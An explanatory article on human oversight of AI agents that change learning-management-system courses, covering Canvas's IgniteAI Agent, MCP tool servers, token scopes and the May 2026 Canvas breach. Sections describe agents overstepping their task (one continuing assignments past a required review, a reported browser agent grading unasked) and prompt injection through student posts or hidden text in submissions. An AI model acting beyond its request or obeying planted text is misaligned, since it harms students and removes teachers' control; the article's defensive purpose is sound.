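# Human oversight of AI agents that change course materials

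## How AI agents reach and change course materials

Schools and universities run their courses through a learning management system (LMS), the software that holds a course's pages, assignments, quizzes, messages and grades. Well-known examples include Canvas, Blackboard, Moodle and Brightspace, and many schools use Google Classroom for the same purpose. An AI agent is a language-model system that plans steps and carries them out with software tools, instead of only producing text. In early 2026 Instructure, which makes Canvas, released an agent inside it. A teacher can ask the agent to set up a week of material or move a batch of deadlines, and it changes the course directly, using the teacher's access rights. Human oversight means keeping the agent's changes correct by limiting what it can reach, checking what it proposes, and finding and undoing any mistakes that get through.

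Agents that do students' coursework for them raise a different problem. GovTech's *AI Agents in Education* describes one, Einstein, that completes Canvas assignments automatically.

### What a course holds

In the LMS, a course is a set of linked items. A page holds text, images and links. An assignment holds instructions, a point value and a due date, and a quiz holds questions and their correct answers. A module puts these items in order, usually by week or topic, so a good page can still be in the wrong place. Most items also have a published state, which controls whether students can see them. A course also includes announcements and messages to students, the work students hand in, and the gradebook.

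Some of these items have effects beyond giving information. Moving a due date changes which students are late, and a message goes to people's inboxes once it is sent. Student data sits in the same course as the teaching material, so software with a teacher's access to one usually has access to the other.

### From drafting to acting

A teacher who asks a chatbot for a quiz has to copy the text, open the course, decide where the quiz belongs and paste it in. This is tedious, but it means she handles every item before her students see it. An agent does these steps for her. Nate Ober, who works on education technology at Amazon Web Services, described the pattern to GovTech as a loop in which the system plans a sequence of steps, acts, observes the results and adjusts until it reaches the goal.

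The language model in an agent still only produces text, but the software around it can act on that text. The software gives the model a list of tools, which are operations it can call, such as fetching a page or creating an assignment. When the model's output contains a tool call, the software carries it out through the LMS's API, the interface through which one program reads or changes data in another, and adds the response to the model's next input. An agent handles a request like "build a module from this page" roughly as follows.

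1. The model asks for the page, and the software fetches its text from the course. The model may also ask for the list of existing modules, to see how the teacher names and orders them.
2. From this material the model makes a plan: say, a module on enzymes with a short introduction, the original page, a discussion and a five-question quiz.
3. The model asks for a new module. This is the first write action, an operation that creates, changes, sends, publishes or deletes something in the LMS. An agent with an approval step stops here, shows the teacher what it is about to do and waits.
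4. The LMS creates the module and replies with an identification number. The model needs that number for the rest of the job, because each new item has to go into a particular module.
5. The model asks for the remaining items one by one and reads each reply. If the LMS rejects the quiz because a required field is missing, the error message also comes back as text, and the model can correct the request and try again.
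6. When nothing on the plan remains, the model writes the teacher an ordinary message that sums up the work.

Each write in this sequence normally takes effect separately, so a job that stops halfway can leave an incomplete module. This can easily happen in Canvas, where Instructure tells users that its agent cannot continue a task once they refresh or leave the page. Prompts also had to name the page rather than say "this page", at least at first. When Instructure opened the agent to administrators, it explained that the agent could identify which course a user was in but not which page was open.

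Amanda Marbury, who teaches biology at Hinds Community College in Mississippi, used the agent for a smaller job of this kind when a new textbook edition forced her to update a course. According to Instructure's *More Time Teaching, Less Time Tasking*, she pointed the agent to an existing assignment page and asked it to create a companion background page. This is a customer story on the vendor's own site, so it is decent evidence of what people use the agent for, but not of how well it works.

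### Approval beforehand and monitoring afterwards

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Canvas's agent works this way. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-23* (2026), it displays a draft of the action and its location in the course, and the instructor approves or rejects it.

With monitoring, the agent acts first, and somebody later checks the course or a log of the agent's actions for mistakes. Students may therefore read a wrong due date and plan their week around it before anyone notices the error, whereas under prior approval the teacher sees the date while it is still only a proposal. Monitoring can, however, catch faults that don't show in any single proposal, such as two quizzes scheduled for the same afternoon.

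Vendors' assurances of control tend to blur this line, and Instructure's are an example. In Instructure's *New & Next Showcase* (2026), an April broadcast, an early adopter says the agent always asks before it does anything. Instructure's product page, *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, says the agent "checks in at key points". In its list of limits, Instructure promises that users review and approve all content and changes before students get them. These assurances differ. An agent that checks in at key points may take other steps without asking, and an agent could write freely to unpublished pages without breaking the promise of review before students see anything.

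### Three routes into a course

The simplest route is an agent that the LMS vendor builds into the product. It works through the vendor's own API with the role of the signed-in user, so a teacher's agent can open only that teacher's courses. It can read course content and, where the vendor allows, student data, but usually nothing outside the LMS. The institution decides whether to switch it on.

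An outside agent comes from someone other than the LMS vendor. It might be a general-purpose AI assistant or a program that a university's own staff wrote. It connects to the LMS's API with an access token, a string that lets a program act as a given user without a password. Increasingly, these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI agents tools and data from other systems. With MCP, a small program between the agent and the LMS publishes a list of tools, which might include "list assignments" and "update page". The agent's software passes that list to the model, and the model's requests go through the same small program to the API.

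What an outside agent can see and do therefore depends on which tools the connecting program offers and what the token permits. Its access can range from reading one course's assignment list to doing nearly everything its user could do. Whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the model, which may have no contract with the school. An incident that involved no AI agent shows how much access a credential alone can give. In May 2026 an attacker ran malicious code in an Instructure support worker's browser, took an API key and began extracting data with it, according to the company's explanation as reported in ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026).

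MCP can also connect Canvas to outside products. Instructure (2025) announced that partner companies could connect their own agents and workflows to its agent, which would then coordinate work across several products from one chat. Wooclap, a partner that makes interactive classroom questions, says in *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) that its link will let instructors generate Wooclap questions inside Canvas. Once such links work, a teacher's request in Canvas can change material in another company's system, so describing an agent as "built in" no longer reliably indicates where it acts.

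The remaining route needs no connection to the LMS. A browser agent operates websites by clicking and typing in a session where the user is logged in. It reads the page as text or as a screenshot, chooses an action, and then checks the page again. It can see whatever the teacher's screen can show, including the gradebook and possibly email open in another tab, and it can do anything the teacher can do by hand. It tends to be slow, and it can click the wrong thing, an error that API calls avoid. It is also the hardest route for an institution to govern. Leaving the vendor's agent switched off does not block a browser agent on a teacher's laptop, and the vendor's limits on its own agent, such as leaving grades alone, do not apply to it.

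### Canvas's IgniteAI Agent

Instructure's IgniteAI Agent is the best-documented example of the built-in kind. The company demonstrated it in July 2025 and released it in stages. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-01-17* (2026) announced a preview for account administrators in the United States, off by default, which reached live Canvas sites on 19 January. Instructors got access on 11 March, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-11* (2026). The option for instructors appears only after an institution turns on the administrators' version, and individual instructors can hide the button. By the end of March the rollout extended to Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-30* (2026) also identified the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, then about a year and a half old,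 and cautioned that Instructure had fully tested the Agent only in English.

The Agent can use more than 500 Canvas APIs, by which Instructure means separate operations for reading or changing something. It can create and organise modules, assignments, quizzes and discussions, edit pages, and export a course. According to the list Instructure gave administrators, it can also look up students, view their progress and performance, put them into groups, grant extensions, track submissions and grades, and draft and send messages. Ryan Lufkin, Instructure's vice president of global academic strategy, gave GovTech an example. When an instructor types "grant this student an extension", the Agent changes the due date. Without being asked, it also prepares a reminder to go out to the student the day before and reminds the instructor to grade that piece separately.

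The IgniteAI Agent is meant to handle many kinds of task, whereas most AI features in an LMS do one job in one place, such as generating rubrics or giving feedback. *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent. Now the Real Test Begins*, an article in the industry newsletter On EdTech, contrasts these features with Instructure's approach, in which a single agent takes a request from anywhere in Canvas and works out how to carry it out. This makes oversight harder because a reviewer may not know in advance what kind of output to expect, as they would with a rubric generator.

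Instructure says the Agent will not modify grades in the Gradebook, the one firm exclusion, and presents this as a deliberate choice rather than a gap to fill later. On its product page, Instructure also says the Agent "can do anything you're able to do in Canvas", which can't be literally true if the exclusion holds; the more specific statement is the better guide. The exclusion is narrow, since the Agent can still read grades and change due dates, which determine who counts as late. In its list of limits, Instructure doesn't explain how it enforces the rule. If the Agent has no tool for writing grades, no prompt can make it change them, but if it has the tool and an instruction not to use it, the rule depends on the model following that instruction.

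How much the Agent can change at once is harder to determine, because Instructure's statements about "bulk" work appear to conflict. The January release notes offered administrators "bulk actions", but when Instructure announced that release, it said the Agent could not yet carry out multi-step operations across large sets of content or courses in a single request. In early March, Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-02* (2026) introduced a way for administrators to post an announcement to several courses from one prompt. A few days later, Instructure (2026) advertised "adjusting all due dates" in its launch statement. These statements can all be true if the Agent could repeat one simple operation many times but could not yet carry out long chains of different operations across many courses.

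In a report on Instructure's July 2026 conference, ListEdTech writes that the Agent can restructure modules across 50 courses at once. In January, Instructure had said that the Agent could not yet do this kind of job. The company may well have lifted the limit since then, but the release notes of 30 March cover regions and the model and don't mention the limit. The 50-course figure rests on this one conference report, which doesn't make clear whether its author saw the operation run or heard it described in a presentation. The report discloses that Instructure paid for the author's travel. A university could find out whether the Agent can do this by testing it on copied courses. The answer matters because a person who can carefully check one rebuilt module is unlikely to do the same for 50 courses' worth.

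Many Canvas users don't have the Agent. In April, Instructure (2026) announced three tiers of Canvas, and only the top one, Canvas Next, includes the Agent. Free access for US institutions was due to end on 30 June, though Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI* gives the date as 31 July. Stevens took the basic tier, which includes discussion summaries, translation and help with writing quiz questions, but not the Agent. Boise State University didn't have the Agent even during the free period. Its *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* (2026) lists both versions as not available as of June.

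### Other systems

Blackboard's documented features are closer to drafting tools. The University of Westminster's *Instructional Design* describes one that lets an instructor who is adding a short comprehension question to a document generate it from that document and other course materials. The AI Design Assistant, described in Seneca Polytechnic's *Introducing Blackboard's AI Design Assistant*, offers suggestions while the instructor designs the course. In both cases, the instructor has already chosen where the AI works and what type of item it works on.

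On EdTech's *InstructureCon Conference Notes 2025* (2025) judged that the ability to act across the whole API clearly set Canvas apart from Anthology (then Blackboard's owner), D2L (which makes Brightspace) and Moodle. It did not name Google Classroom as a rival. The comparison dates from the summer of 2025, before Instructure had shipped anything, and competitors have had more than a year to respond, so it may not describe what they sell today. A school can also use an agent in its courses without its LMS vendor building one. Brightspace, Moodle and Google Classroom all have APIs that an outside agent can use, and a browser agent can work on any of them.

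### How many people use them

Nobody has published a good count of teachers who let an agent change their courses. The closest independent evidence suggests low use of AI of any kind inside the LMS. In September 2026, Instructure's *EdTech Top 40* analysed for the first time which external tools people in higher education integrate into Canvas most often, covering nearly 19.5 million users. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026), published in Inside Higher Ed, reported that the most popular AI tool did not reach the top 100. Instructure (2026) also ranked tools in US K-12 education, using launch data from 12.7 million people, about 618,000 of them educators. Google Gemini, in 38th place, was the only large language model in the top 40.

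These rankings count external tools that people open from within Canvas, so they leave out the IgniteAI Agent, which is part of Canvas, as well as browser agents and chatbots in other tabs. They are good evidence that teachers have not taken up AI add-ons in large numbers, but they don't show much about the use of agents.

In late 2025, Instructure claimed that over 30,000 educators were already using its own Agent. That number is surprising because the product was still in early-adopter programmes and opened in January to administrators only. By March, according to Instructure, administrators at hundreds of institutions had used it. Neither figure distinguishes people who rely on the Agent from people who tried it once, or changing a course from asking questions.

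About 50 people tried other Instructure AI features, but not the Agent, in CU Boulder's *Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview* between March and June 2026. The project team concluded from limited survey feedback that no feature seemed to meaningfully change or improve the faculty's experience of Canvas. Participants found that the quiz-question generator took a lot of effort and produced poor questions.

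Use of AI in the broad sense is much more common. In a survey of 1,125 educators, students and parents that Instructure (2026) released in July, 61% of higher-education instructors and 68% of K-12 educators said they used AI in class at least occasionally. The question covered everything from chatbots to agents. In the higher-education group, 41% reported no formal training in AI and only 11% called their training comprehensive. In the K-12 group, the figures were 45% and 8%.

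## How a delegated change to a course goes wrong

An LMS checks whether a teacher has permission to make a change and whether the request is in the proper form, but it can't check whether she intended the change. If an agent using her permissions asks to move the wrong quiz, the LMS moves it and reports success, and the agent then tells her the job is done. This kind of failure differs from a factual error in generated material, such as a wrong answer in a quiz key. Even if everything the agent writes is true, a change can harm students because it was made in the wrong place, came at the wrong time or replaced something better.

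### Requests with gaps in them

The title of MathWorks' article on agents in physics teaching, *Hey AI, Add Computation to My Modern Physics Course. Thanks*, is a request that leaves out important details. A colleague who got that request would ask which weeks it covers, whether the new exercises count towards the grade and what they replace. An agent can also ask, but it can instead decide these points itself and carry on. If it makes each exercise worth ten points in a course that grades by total points, every earlier assignment counts for a smaller share of the grade, and students may only find out from the gradebook.

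A request can sound complete but cover more than the teacher intends. If a teacher asks an agent to "publish everything in Week 6" and that module includes a hidden answer key, an agent that follows the request literally will show students the answers. The teacher would have left the key hidden because she remembers why she hid it, but the LMS records only that it is hidden.

Everyday words can also be ambiguous inside an LMS. In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, the presenter says users needn't worry about technical terms, except for a few Canvas ones "just to make sure that things are right". Even a simple request can need one of those terms. "Close the essay on Friday" could refer to the due date, after which Canvas can still accept late work, or to the date when it stops accepting submissions. A student who tries to submit on Saturday would be marked late in the first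 case and locked out in the second.

### The wrong course, section or item

A teacher may have this autumn's biology course, last spring's and a spare copy for trying things out in the same LMS, each with a "Quiz 3". An agent working through the API tells the courses and quizzes apart by ID number, and if it picks the wrong number at the start, every later step applies to the wrong course or quiz. The LMS shows no error message, because the teacher has editing rights in all three courses.

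An agent can also confuse two sections of the same course. Suppose a teacher cancels Tuesday's class for one section and the agent posts the announcement to the other. Students in the second section would miss a class that takes place, while those in the first would turn up to an empty room. A closing summary such as "I've told your biology students that Tuesday's class is cancelled" wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't name the section.

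An agent that works through a browser also has to find the right controls on the page. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported research in which agents fell short on browsing tasks despite claims that they could do them. This is relevant to an agent that clicks through Canvas in a teacher's browser, and much less so to one that calls the API. Such failures can affect students, for example when an agent creates an assignment but gets stuck before setting its due date, which leaves them without a deadline.

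### Good text overwritten

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to add a lab-safety rule to the syllabus page. LMS APIs typically offer no operation for inserting a sentence, so the agent fetches the whole page, the model writes it out again with the rule added, and the software replaces the old version with the new one. If the model drops or rewords anything else, the original text is no longer on the page.

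The losses are usually small, which makes them hard to spot. The new page might lack the link to a booking form, or the image description that a blind student's screen reader read aloud. A sentence allowing late work "with a doctor's note" might come back as "in exceptional circumstances", which changes the rule. Students who read the syllabus in September have no reason to read it again, so two students can follow different rules without either of them knowing. The teacher can recover the old wording only if the LMS keeps earlier versions.

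### One mistake across many items

Someone who types 40 deadlines by hand will probably get one or two wrong. An agent can make isolated mistakes too, but it can also apply the same misunderstanding to all 40.

A delegated change can easily go wrong because of time zones. Canvas's API can take times in UTC, the world's reference time, while teachers and students see local time. If an agent sends 11:59 pm as UTC without converting it, a course in New York gets November deadlines of 6:59 pm. The day is right on every assignment, so someone skimming the list of dates sees nothing odd. Students who always submit at 10 pm are then late on every assignment.

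Once somebody notices a uniform mistake, they know what to look for elsewhere. But until then, it affects everyone in the course. If agents can restructure 50 courses at once, as ListEdTech reported Canvas's agents can, the mistake could affect everyone in all of them.

### Moving every due date a week later

Suppose a teacher has been ill, and on the morning of Monday 9 November 2026 she tells an agent to "move every due date one week later". Her course has 40 assignments: 24 are past, one is a quiz that opened on Sunday, and 15 are still to come. Section A hands in work on Wednesdays and Section B on Thursdays. Three students in Section A have disability extensions until Friday. Each assignment therefore has three due dates, so the course has 120. There is a holiday from 23 to 27 November, and term ends on 11 December.

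Taken literally, the request moves all 120 dates. A sensible assistant would sort them first.

| Assignments | Due now | One week later | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 past assignments | Latest: 4–6 November | Latest: 11–13 November | Leave alone |
| The open quiz | 11–13 November | 18–20 November | Leave alone unless the teacher decides otherwise |
| 3 others due this week | 11–13 November | 18–20 November | Move |
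| 4 due next week | 18–20 November | 25–27 November, during the holiday | Ask; 2–4 December becomes free |
| 4 due after the holiday | 2–4 December | 9–11 December | Move |
| 4 due in the last week | 9–11 December | 16–18 December, after term ends | Ask |

Only seven assignments, which account for 21 of the 120 dates, can move without a further decision. Another eight need an answer from the teacher. If she leaves the last four where they are, for example, students will have eight assignments due in the final week. The other 25 should keep their current dates.

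Moving due dates that have already passed changes the record of which work was late. If a student submitted an essay on 23 October, two days late, and the due date moves to 28 October, the LMS counts the essay as on time and may remove the late penalty. Classmates who rushed to meet the original deadline get no benefit. The most recent past assignments are a bigger problem because their new due dates are still in the future. If the teacher has already posted model answers, a student who skipped the work can copy them and submit on time.

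The quiz has a closing time as well as a due date. If the agent moves only the due date, a Section A student reads "due 18 November", puts the quiz off until the weekend and finds that it locked on the night of the 11th. An LMS may refuse a due date that falls after the closing time. The agent then gets an error message, and the obvious fix is to move the closing time too. That keeps the quiz open for an extra week, and students who took it on Sunday can tell the others what was in it.

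The three students with extended time are the easiest to harm without anyone noticing, because an LMS may store their dates separately from the section's. If the agent changes only the section dates, an essay due this week moves to Wednesday 18 November for most of Section A but stays due on Friday 13 November for these three, which gives them five days less than their classmates. Each of them sees only a personal date, which hasn't changed, so nothing looks wrong to them. The agent could also set one date for everybody, which would remove the extensions and Section B's extra day.

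While the agent is only proposing the change, students still see the old dates. Once it starts making the change, the dates move one at a time, so a student who refreshes her calendar may find that the lab report has moved and the essay hasn't. If the job stops halfway, the course is left with a mix of old and new dates. When it finishes, calendars and to-do lists show the new dates, and students may get a notification for each change, depending on their settings. By evening some will have rearranged their week. If the teacher discovers the problem on Tuesday and restores the old dates, a student who put off the essay due Wednesday has only one day left to write it.

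The teacher could give a better instruction by naming the assignments to move and explaining what to do about the quiz, the extensions, the holiday and the end of term. But she would have to remember all of these, and she may have used the agent to avoid going through the course item by item.

### Work beyond the request

When Canvas's agent extends a student's deadline, it also prepares a reminder that the teacher didn't request but that most teachers would probably want. Extra steps become a problem when they take effect automatically, or when the agent skips something the teacher treats as a condition.

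Ruth, in *Teaching with OpenClaw*, describes an agent that skipped a required review while doing a student's work. It wrote an annotated bibliography that was mostly within the range of a strong student, then continued through the assignment sequence unprompted, and its work got worse as it went. Ruth told it that a teacher or another student had to review each assignment before it started the next, and wrote about 700 words of feedback. A student would normally know to wait for the review, but an agent may have no way of knowing unless someone writes the rule down where the agent will read it.

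Teachers' work includes many similar pauses. A second marker may have to see the essays before grades are released, or a department may have to approve a changed exam. If these rules are not written down, or are only in an old email, an agent that finds an unfinished task in the LMS has no reason to wait.

Teachers' agents also face the difficulty in Ruth's account. They have to work out where a task ends, and a course contains plenty of related work. But one account isn't enough to establish how often agents do more than they were asked, which depends on the model, the instructions and the task. If the agent has to show a draft first, as Canvas's does, the teacher can stop an extra step before it takes effect.

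An agent's tools also limit how far it can go beyond its task. Instructure says its own agent will not modify grades in the Gradebook. *Canvas Agent*, the web page of an outside tool, advertises "full access" to Canvas for Anthropic's Claude through the user's access token, and lists posting grades among the tool's functions. The same misjudgement about where a task ends could therefore change a student's grade through the outside tool but not through Instructure's agent.

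### The report about Comet

The AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. According to *AI Agents*, a guidance page from the University of Missouri System, Comet "is said to have" logged into Canvas and begun grading and writing feedback without being asked.

The Missouri page names no person, date or source for its report of an agent grading a class, although it names the people behind the other demonstrations it describes. They include David Wiley, who had OpenAI's agent take a quiz in Canvas, and Anna Mills, who tried Comet on quizzes and discussions. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills says Comet "jumped right into completing quizzes" when she tested it, but she was using student mode in a free Canvas account with no real student data. Her test could not have shown the agent grading a class, because students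 don't have permission to grade. The report therefore can't be traced past the Missouri page, which is itself repeating what someone else said.

The story is still plausible. Cursive, an education-software vendor that tested its own product against Perplexity's Comet browser, writes that Comet can grade and mark students for a teacher. *Comet*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents, says that users have few chances to step in with feedback. The Index's reviewers never saw Comet ask for approval, although the user can watch its actions in a sidebar and stop it at any time. The entry describes the 2025 product, and Perplexity may have changed Comet since.

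None of this shows that Comet graded anyone's work unasked. The user may have asked for something broad, such as dealing with the to-do list, where ungraded work appears as a task. In that case, the agent would have taken a vague request literally, which is a more ordinary failure than grading unprompted.

If it did happen in a live course, the effect on students would have depended on the assignment's posting policy. Instructure's *How do I leave feedback comments for student submissions in SpeedGrader* explains that a score entered in SpeedGrader, Canvas's grading screen, goes to the Gradebook automatically when the grader moves on to the next submission. Comments need a separate step before students can see them. A teacher can choose a manual posting policy for the assignment, which hides both until she has finished. Without that policy, a browser agent that types a score and clicks "next"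 could show a student a grade the teacher has never seen.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A language model receives the teacher's request and the material it fetches as text in the same input. Developers train models to follow the request and treat the rest as information, but a model can mistake text in the material for an instruction. Such text is called prompt injection. The University of Missouri System calls it the main vulnerability of agentic browsers and warns that hidden text in an email or on a web page can direct an agent to bypass security safeguards.

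Text that an agent could mistake for instructions can enter a course through students' files and discussion posts, or through web pages that teachers link to but other people control. Normally a student's post can't change anything else in the course, because the student's account lacks permission. But a teacher's agent that reads the post has the teacher's permissions. If it mistakes part of the post for an instruction, it could change a deadline, message the class or expose other students' data.

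Grading is an obvious target because the student benefits directly. Watkins (2025), who trains faculty in AI literacy at the University of Mississippi, argued that AI grading "will never be secure" for this reason, and that a phrase hidden in an assignment is enough to get past even the most advanced models. He made the argument in a social media post without test results, so claims this broad are hard to assess. But a grading tool has to read what students submit, so a school can't protect it by keeping untrusted text away from it.

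Text that misleads an agent needn't be malicious. Course templates often contain notes for instructors, such as "delete this page before term starts". A teacher who finds this note in November knows that it is out of date or refers to the template's sample page. An agent she has asked to tidy the module might follow the note and delete the page.

It is hard to find out how often planted text works on the products teachers might use. The AI Agent Index records that the browser company Brave found a prompt-injection flaw in Perplexity's Comet, and that Perplexity says it has safeguards and tests for such attacks. But the Index found no published results from Perplexity's safety tests and no testing by third parties. Brave's finding shows that planted text could work on Comet at the time, but not how often. A rate from another product would be a poor substitute, since it would depend on that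 product's model and defences and on the attacks the testers chose.

### Whether agents have damaged live courses

None of these sources documents an AI agent damaging a live course, and none was meant to find such cases. The Comet story is hearsay, Mills used an account without students, and Ruth's agent was doing assignments rather than editing them.

The closest thing to a first-hand case is in EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, where an engineering teacher describes an AI grading assistant that could return a grade and a comment to a student before he had reviewed them. He removed the feature after a student thanked him for words he hadn't written. The tool had worked as he designed it, but machine-written feedback had reached a student as if it were the teacher's own.

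The lack of documented damage is only weak evidence that agents are safe in courses. Canvas's agent became available to instructors in March 2026, so there has been little time for problems to be reported publicly. Also, nobody would publish most of the failures described here. A teacher who finds a wrong deadline corrects it and apologises to the class, and a student whose extension has disappeared may assume that the date on the screen is right.

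## Read-only defaults and narrow permissions

A teacher can try to prevent such mistakes by adding a warning to her request, such as "don't touch any grades", but the model then has to apply the warning correctly at every step. It might treat moving a due date as allowed, even when the move cancels a late penalty. It might also stop following the warning partway through a long job, or follow planted text that contradicts it.

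The LMS checks an agent's permissions when a request arrives, after the model has decided what to do, and refuses any operation that the agent's credential doesn't allow. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works even if the model has misread a warning.

An agent can still make mistakes within its permissions, such as editing the wrong page. The safest starting point is therefore read-only access, which lets an agent view material but not create, change, send or delete anything. The institution can then add write permissions as particular jobs need them.

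### Tool servers that can only read

An agent that connects through MCP can call only the tools that the connecting program, or server, offers. The server passes each call to Canvas as a request with a verb: GET fetches data, POST creates something, PUT changes it and DELETE removes it. A server that can send only GET requests can't change a course, whichever tools the model calls.

Glama's *mcp-server-canvas-lms*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, describes a server of this kind. The server's thirteen tools read courses, assignments, grades, submissions, announcements, modules, pages and files. Its developer built it for students, but the design would also suit a teacher who wants an agent to look through a course.

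The limit applies only to requests that go through that server. The server logs in to Canvas with a personal access token, which has all of its owner's permissions. If the agent can also open files and run commands on her computer, as coding agents can, it could find the token in a settings file and send Canvas a write request directly. A thief who copied the file could also use the token to send write requests.

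*Canvas Agent*, the outside tool that can post grades, has the opposite default. Its setup program registers all three of its servers, which have 134 tools in total. One server includes tools for deleting and resetting whole courses. Users can remove that server and another that handles pages and messages, but the documentation presents this as a way to save space in the model's input, not as a safety measure. The remaining server can still enter grades in bulk.

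### Scopes on keys the institution issues

Putting the limit in the credential itself is safer. In Canvas, an administrator can create a developer key, which identifies an outside program to the LMS. When a teacher authorises the program, Canvas gives it a token tied to that key. Instructure's *Developer Keys* explains that the administrator can attach scopes to the key, each of which pairs an HTTP verb, such as GET, with a type of data. For example, the scope for `GET /api/v1/courses/:course_id/rubrics` lets a program read a course's rubrics but not edit them. If the administrator grants only GET scopes, every token from that key is read-only. Canvas rejects any other request with the error "401 Unauthorized", even if the program gives the model a tool for making it.

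An administrator can get several details wrong:

- Canvas has to be enforcing the scopes. Instructure turns enforcement on by default for new keys, but without it a token reaches everything its user can. If an administrator switches enforcement off later, tokens that Canvas has already issued gain this wider access too.
- Some read requests can return more than their names suggest. A program that asks for a list of assignments can ask Canvas to include each assignment's submissions in the reply. Canvas ignores this extra request from a scoped token unless the administrator has turned on "Allow Include Parameters".
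- A scope doesn't name a course. The `:course_id` in the example stands for any course number, so the token works in every course the teacher can open.

Other systems have similar controls. In Moodle, an administrator can define a service as a list of permitted functions and issue tokens that work only for that service. Brightspace uses scopes that name a type of data and an action, such as reading.

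### Roles, separate accounts and sandbox courses

Roles and enrolments can supply the limits that scopes lack. A role is the set of permissions a person has in a course. Canvas has a Designer role for people who build courses, and Moodle lets administrators define their own roles. An institution can set up a role that allows editing pages and assignments but not viewing grades. Administrators can change what a role permits, so they should check the local settings, including whether the role gives access to the class list, before relying on it.

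Narrow permissions don't help if the agent signs in as the teacher, because it then has her role. The agent needs its own account, enrolled as a designer in the one course where it will work. Even if its credential has no scopes, the agent can then reach only that course. However, someone has to create the account, enrol it and remember to remove it.

A sandbox course is a copy with no enrolled students. An agent can rebuild a module there without anyone receiving a wrong deadline, and the teacher can copy the finished module into the live course. But the sandbox only protects students from the agent's mistakes if the agent's account can't open the live course. Otherwise "work only in the sandbox" is just an instruction, which an agent can violate by accident if it confuses two similar courses.

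Canvas also has a test environment separate from the live site. Instructure's *How do I add a developer API key for an account?* describes a "Test Cluster Only" setting, which creates a key that works only there. This is a good way to try out a new agent, but a test environment may contain student data. EDUCAUSE Review's *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026) reports that, after the May 2026 breach, university staff asked whether attackers had reached test environments containing real data.

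### Why personal tokens are risky

If an institution allows personal tokens, a teacher can generate one in her Canvas settings and paste it into the agent's configuration. According to the University of Missouri System's *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens*, the token carries all its owner's rights, and she can't make it read-only or limit it to one course. A token she created to check links could therefore also change grades and message her classes.

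The token also bypasses multi-factor authentication (a second login step, such as entering a code from a phone), so anyone who obtains it can use it from anywhere. Investigators would have trouble working out what happened, because Canvas's logs don't reliably show which program made a request.

For these reasons, the University of Missouri System doesn't normally give people personal Canvas tokens. Its *Canvas user API token policy* allows exceptions for instructors with a teaching appointment and for staff who need a token for their department or role, but never for students. Each exception needs approval and a legitimate purpose, and the university issues and manages the token centrally. Holders may not share a token with an unapproved company or program, and they are responsible for anything done with it. The policy also warns that an AI agent can send enough requests to slow Canvas down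 for everyone. Missouri published an earlier version in March 2026, before the breach, so the policy was not a reaction to it.

According to BYU-Idaho's *Canvas API Token Request Process*, users request tokens through a form, and the university gives students read-only tokens and employees tokens with permissions suited to their jobs. Missouri's claim that tokens can't be read-only refers to tokens that users generate themselves. BYU-Idaho doesn't explain how it enforces the read-only limit, but a scoped developer key would be one way.

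### Expiry dates and administrator switches

Instructure has since dealt with one of Missouri's complaints, that tokens last too long. Tufts University's *Canvas Updates for Fall 2026* (2026) reports that on 22 July Instructure limited instructors' tokens to 90 days and students' to 30. Ohio State University's *CarmenCanvas* (2026) adds that Instructure expired all existing personal tokens and that universities can't change the new maximum. Ohio State had disabled personal tokens in May and re-enabled them in August for instructors only.

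Expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen token keeps working, but it doesn't narrow what the token can do before it expires. A ninety-day token lasts most of a term, far too long for a job that takes an afternoon. The limit can also interfere with legitimate uses, and the University of Minnesota (2026) warned its staff that the change might disrupt their scripts.

*Strengthening Security in Canvas*, by Instructure's AlexisNast, describes settings from autumn 2025 that let administrators stop students, or everyone except administrators, from creating personal tokens. Administrators can also look up a user's tokens, see each one's stated purpose and delete any they don't want. Some outside products use Instructure's global developer keys, which an administrator can turn on or off for the whole institution. None of these settings is specific to a course, so an institution can allow an agent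 in one course and not another only through the agent's enrolment.

Missouri also tells its staff that Instructure will withdraw personal tokens in the first half of 2027 and that a replacement is not certain. A university planning to connect agents with these tokens should ask Instructure about the withdrawal before building anything that depends on them.

### The May 2026 Canvas breach

The Canvas breach shows how much an attacker can do with someone else's access. According to Report URI's *Case Study*, a user of the free version of Canvas filed a support ticket on 22 April containing a file with hidden code. A customer-service worker opened the file on 25 April, and the code ran in the worker's logged-in browser session. Between 28 and 30 April, the attacker used that session to call Canvas's APIs and extract data. In ListEdTech's account, the attacker took an API key instead, but in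 both accounts the access belonged to a support worker.

On 7 May the attackers used another flaw to put a ransom message on schools' login pages, and Instructure took Canvas offline. The law firm Reed Smith writes that dozens of institutions had to postpone or cancel final exams, extend grading deadlines or move to other platforms.

Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) lists usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages among the affected data. It says the attackers did not compromise course content, submissions or credentials. Reed Smith's list of confirmed data also includes student ID numbers. ShinyHunters, the criminal group responsible, claimed to have 3.65 terabytes of data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools, including "billions" of private messages. The group was demanding a ransom, though some accounts repeat its figures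 without saying where they came from. Helme's *The Instructure Canvas Breach 2026* gives 275 million as the number of students who use Canvas, while Reed Smith puts its active users at over 30 million.

The effect varied between institutions. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute reported in its *Update on Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* that Instructure had told it the breach did not affect any of the institute's data. Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported in July that the attackers had accessed messages between its users but not the data used to set up their accounts. Instructure announced on 11 May that it had reached an agreement with the attacker and received digital confirmation that the data had been destroyed. Reed Smith calls this a ransom payment and notes that nobody can independently verify that all the copies are gone.

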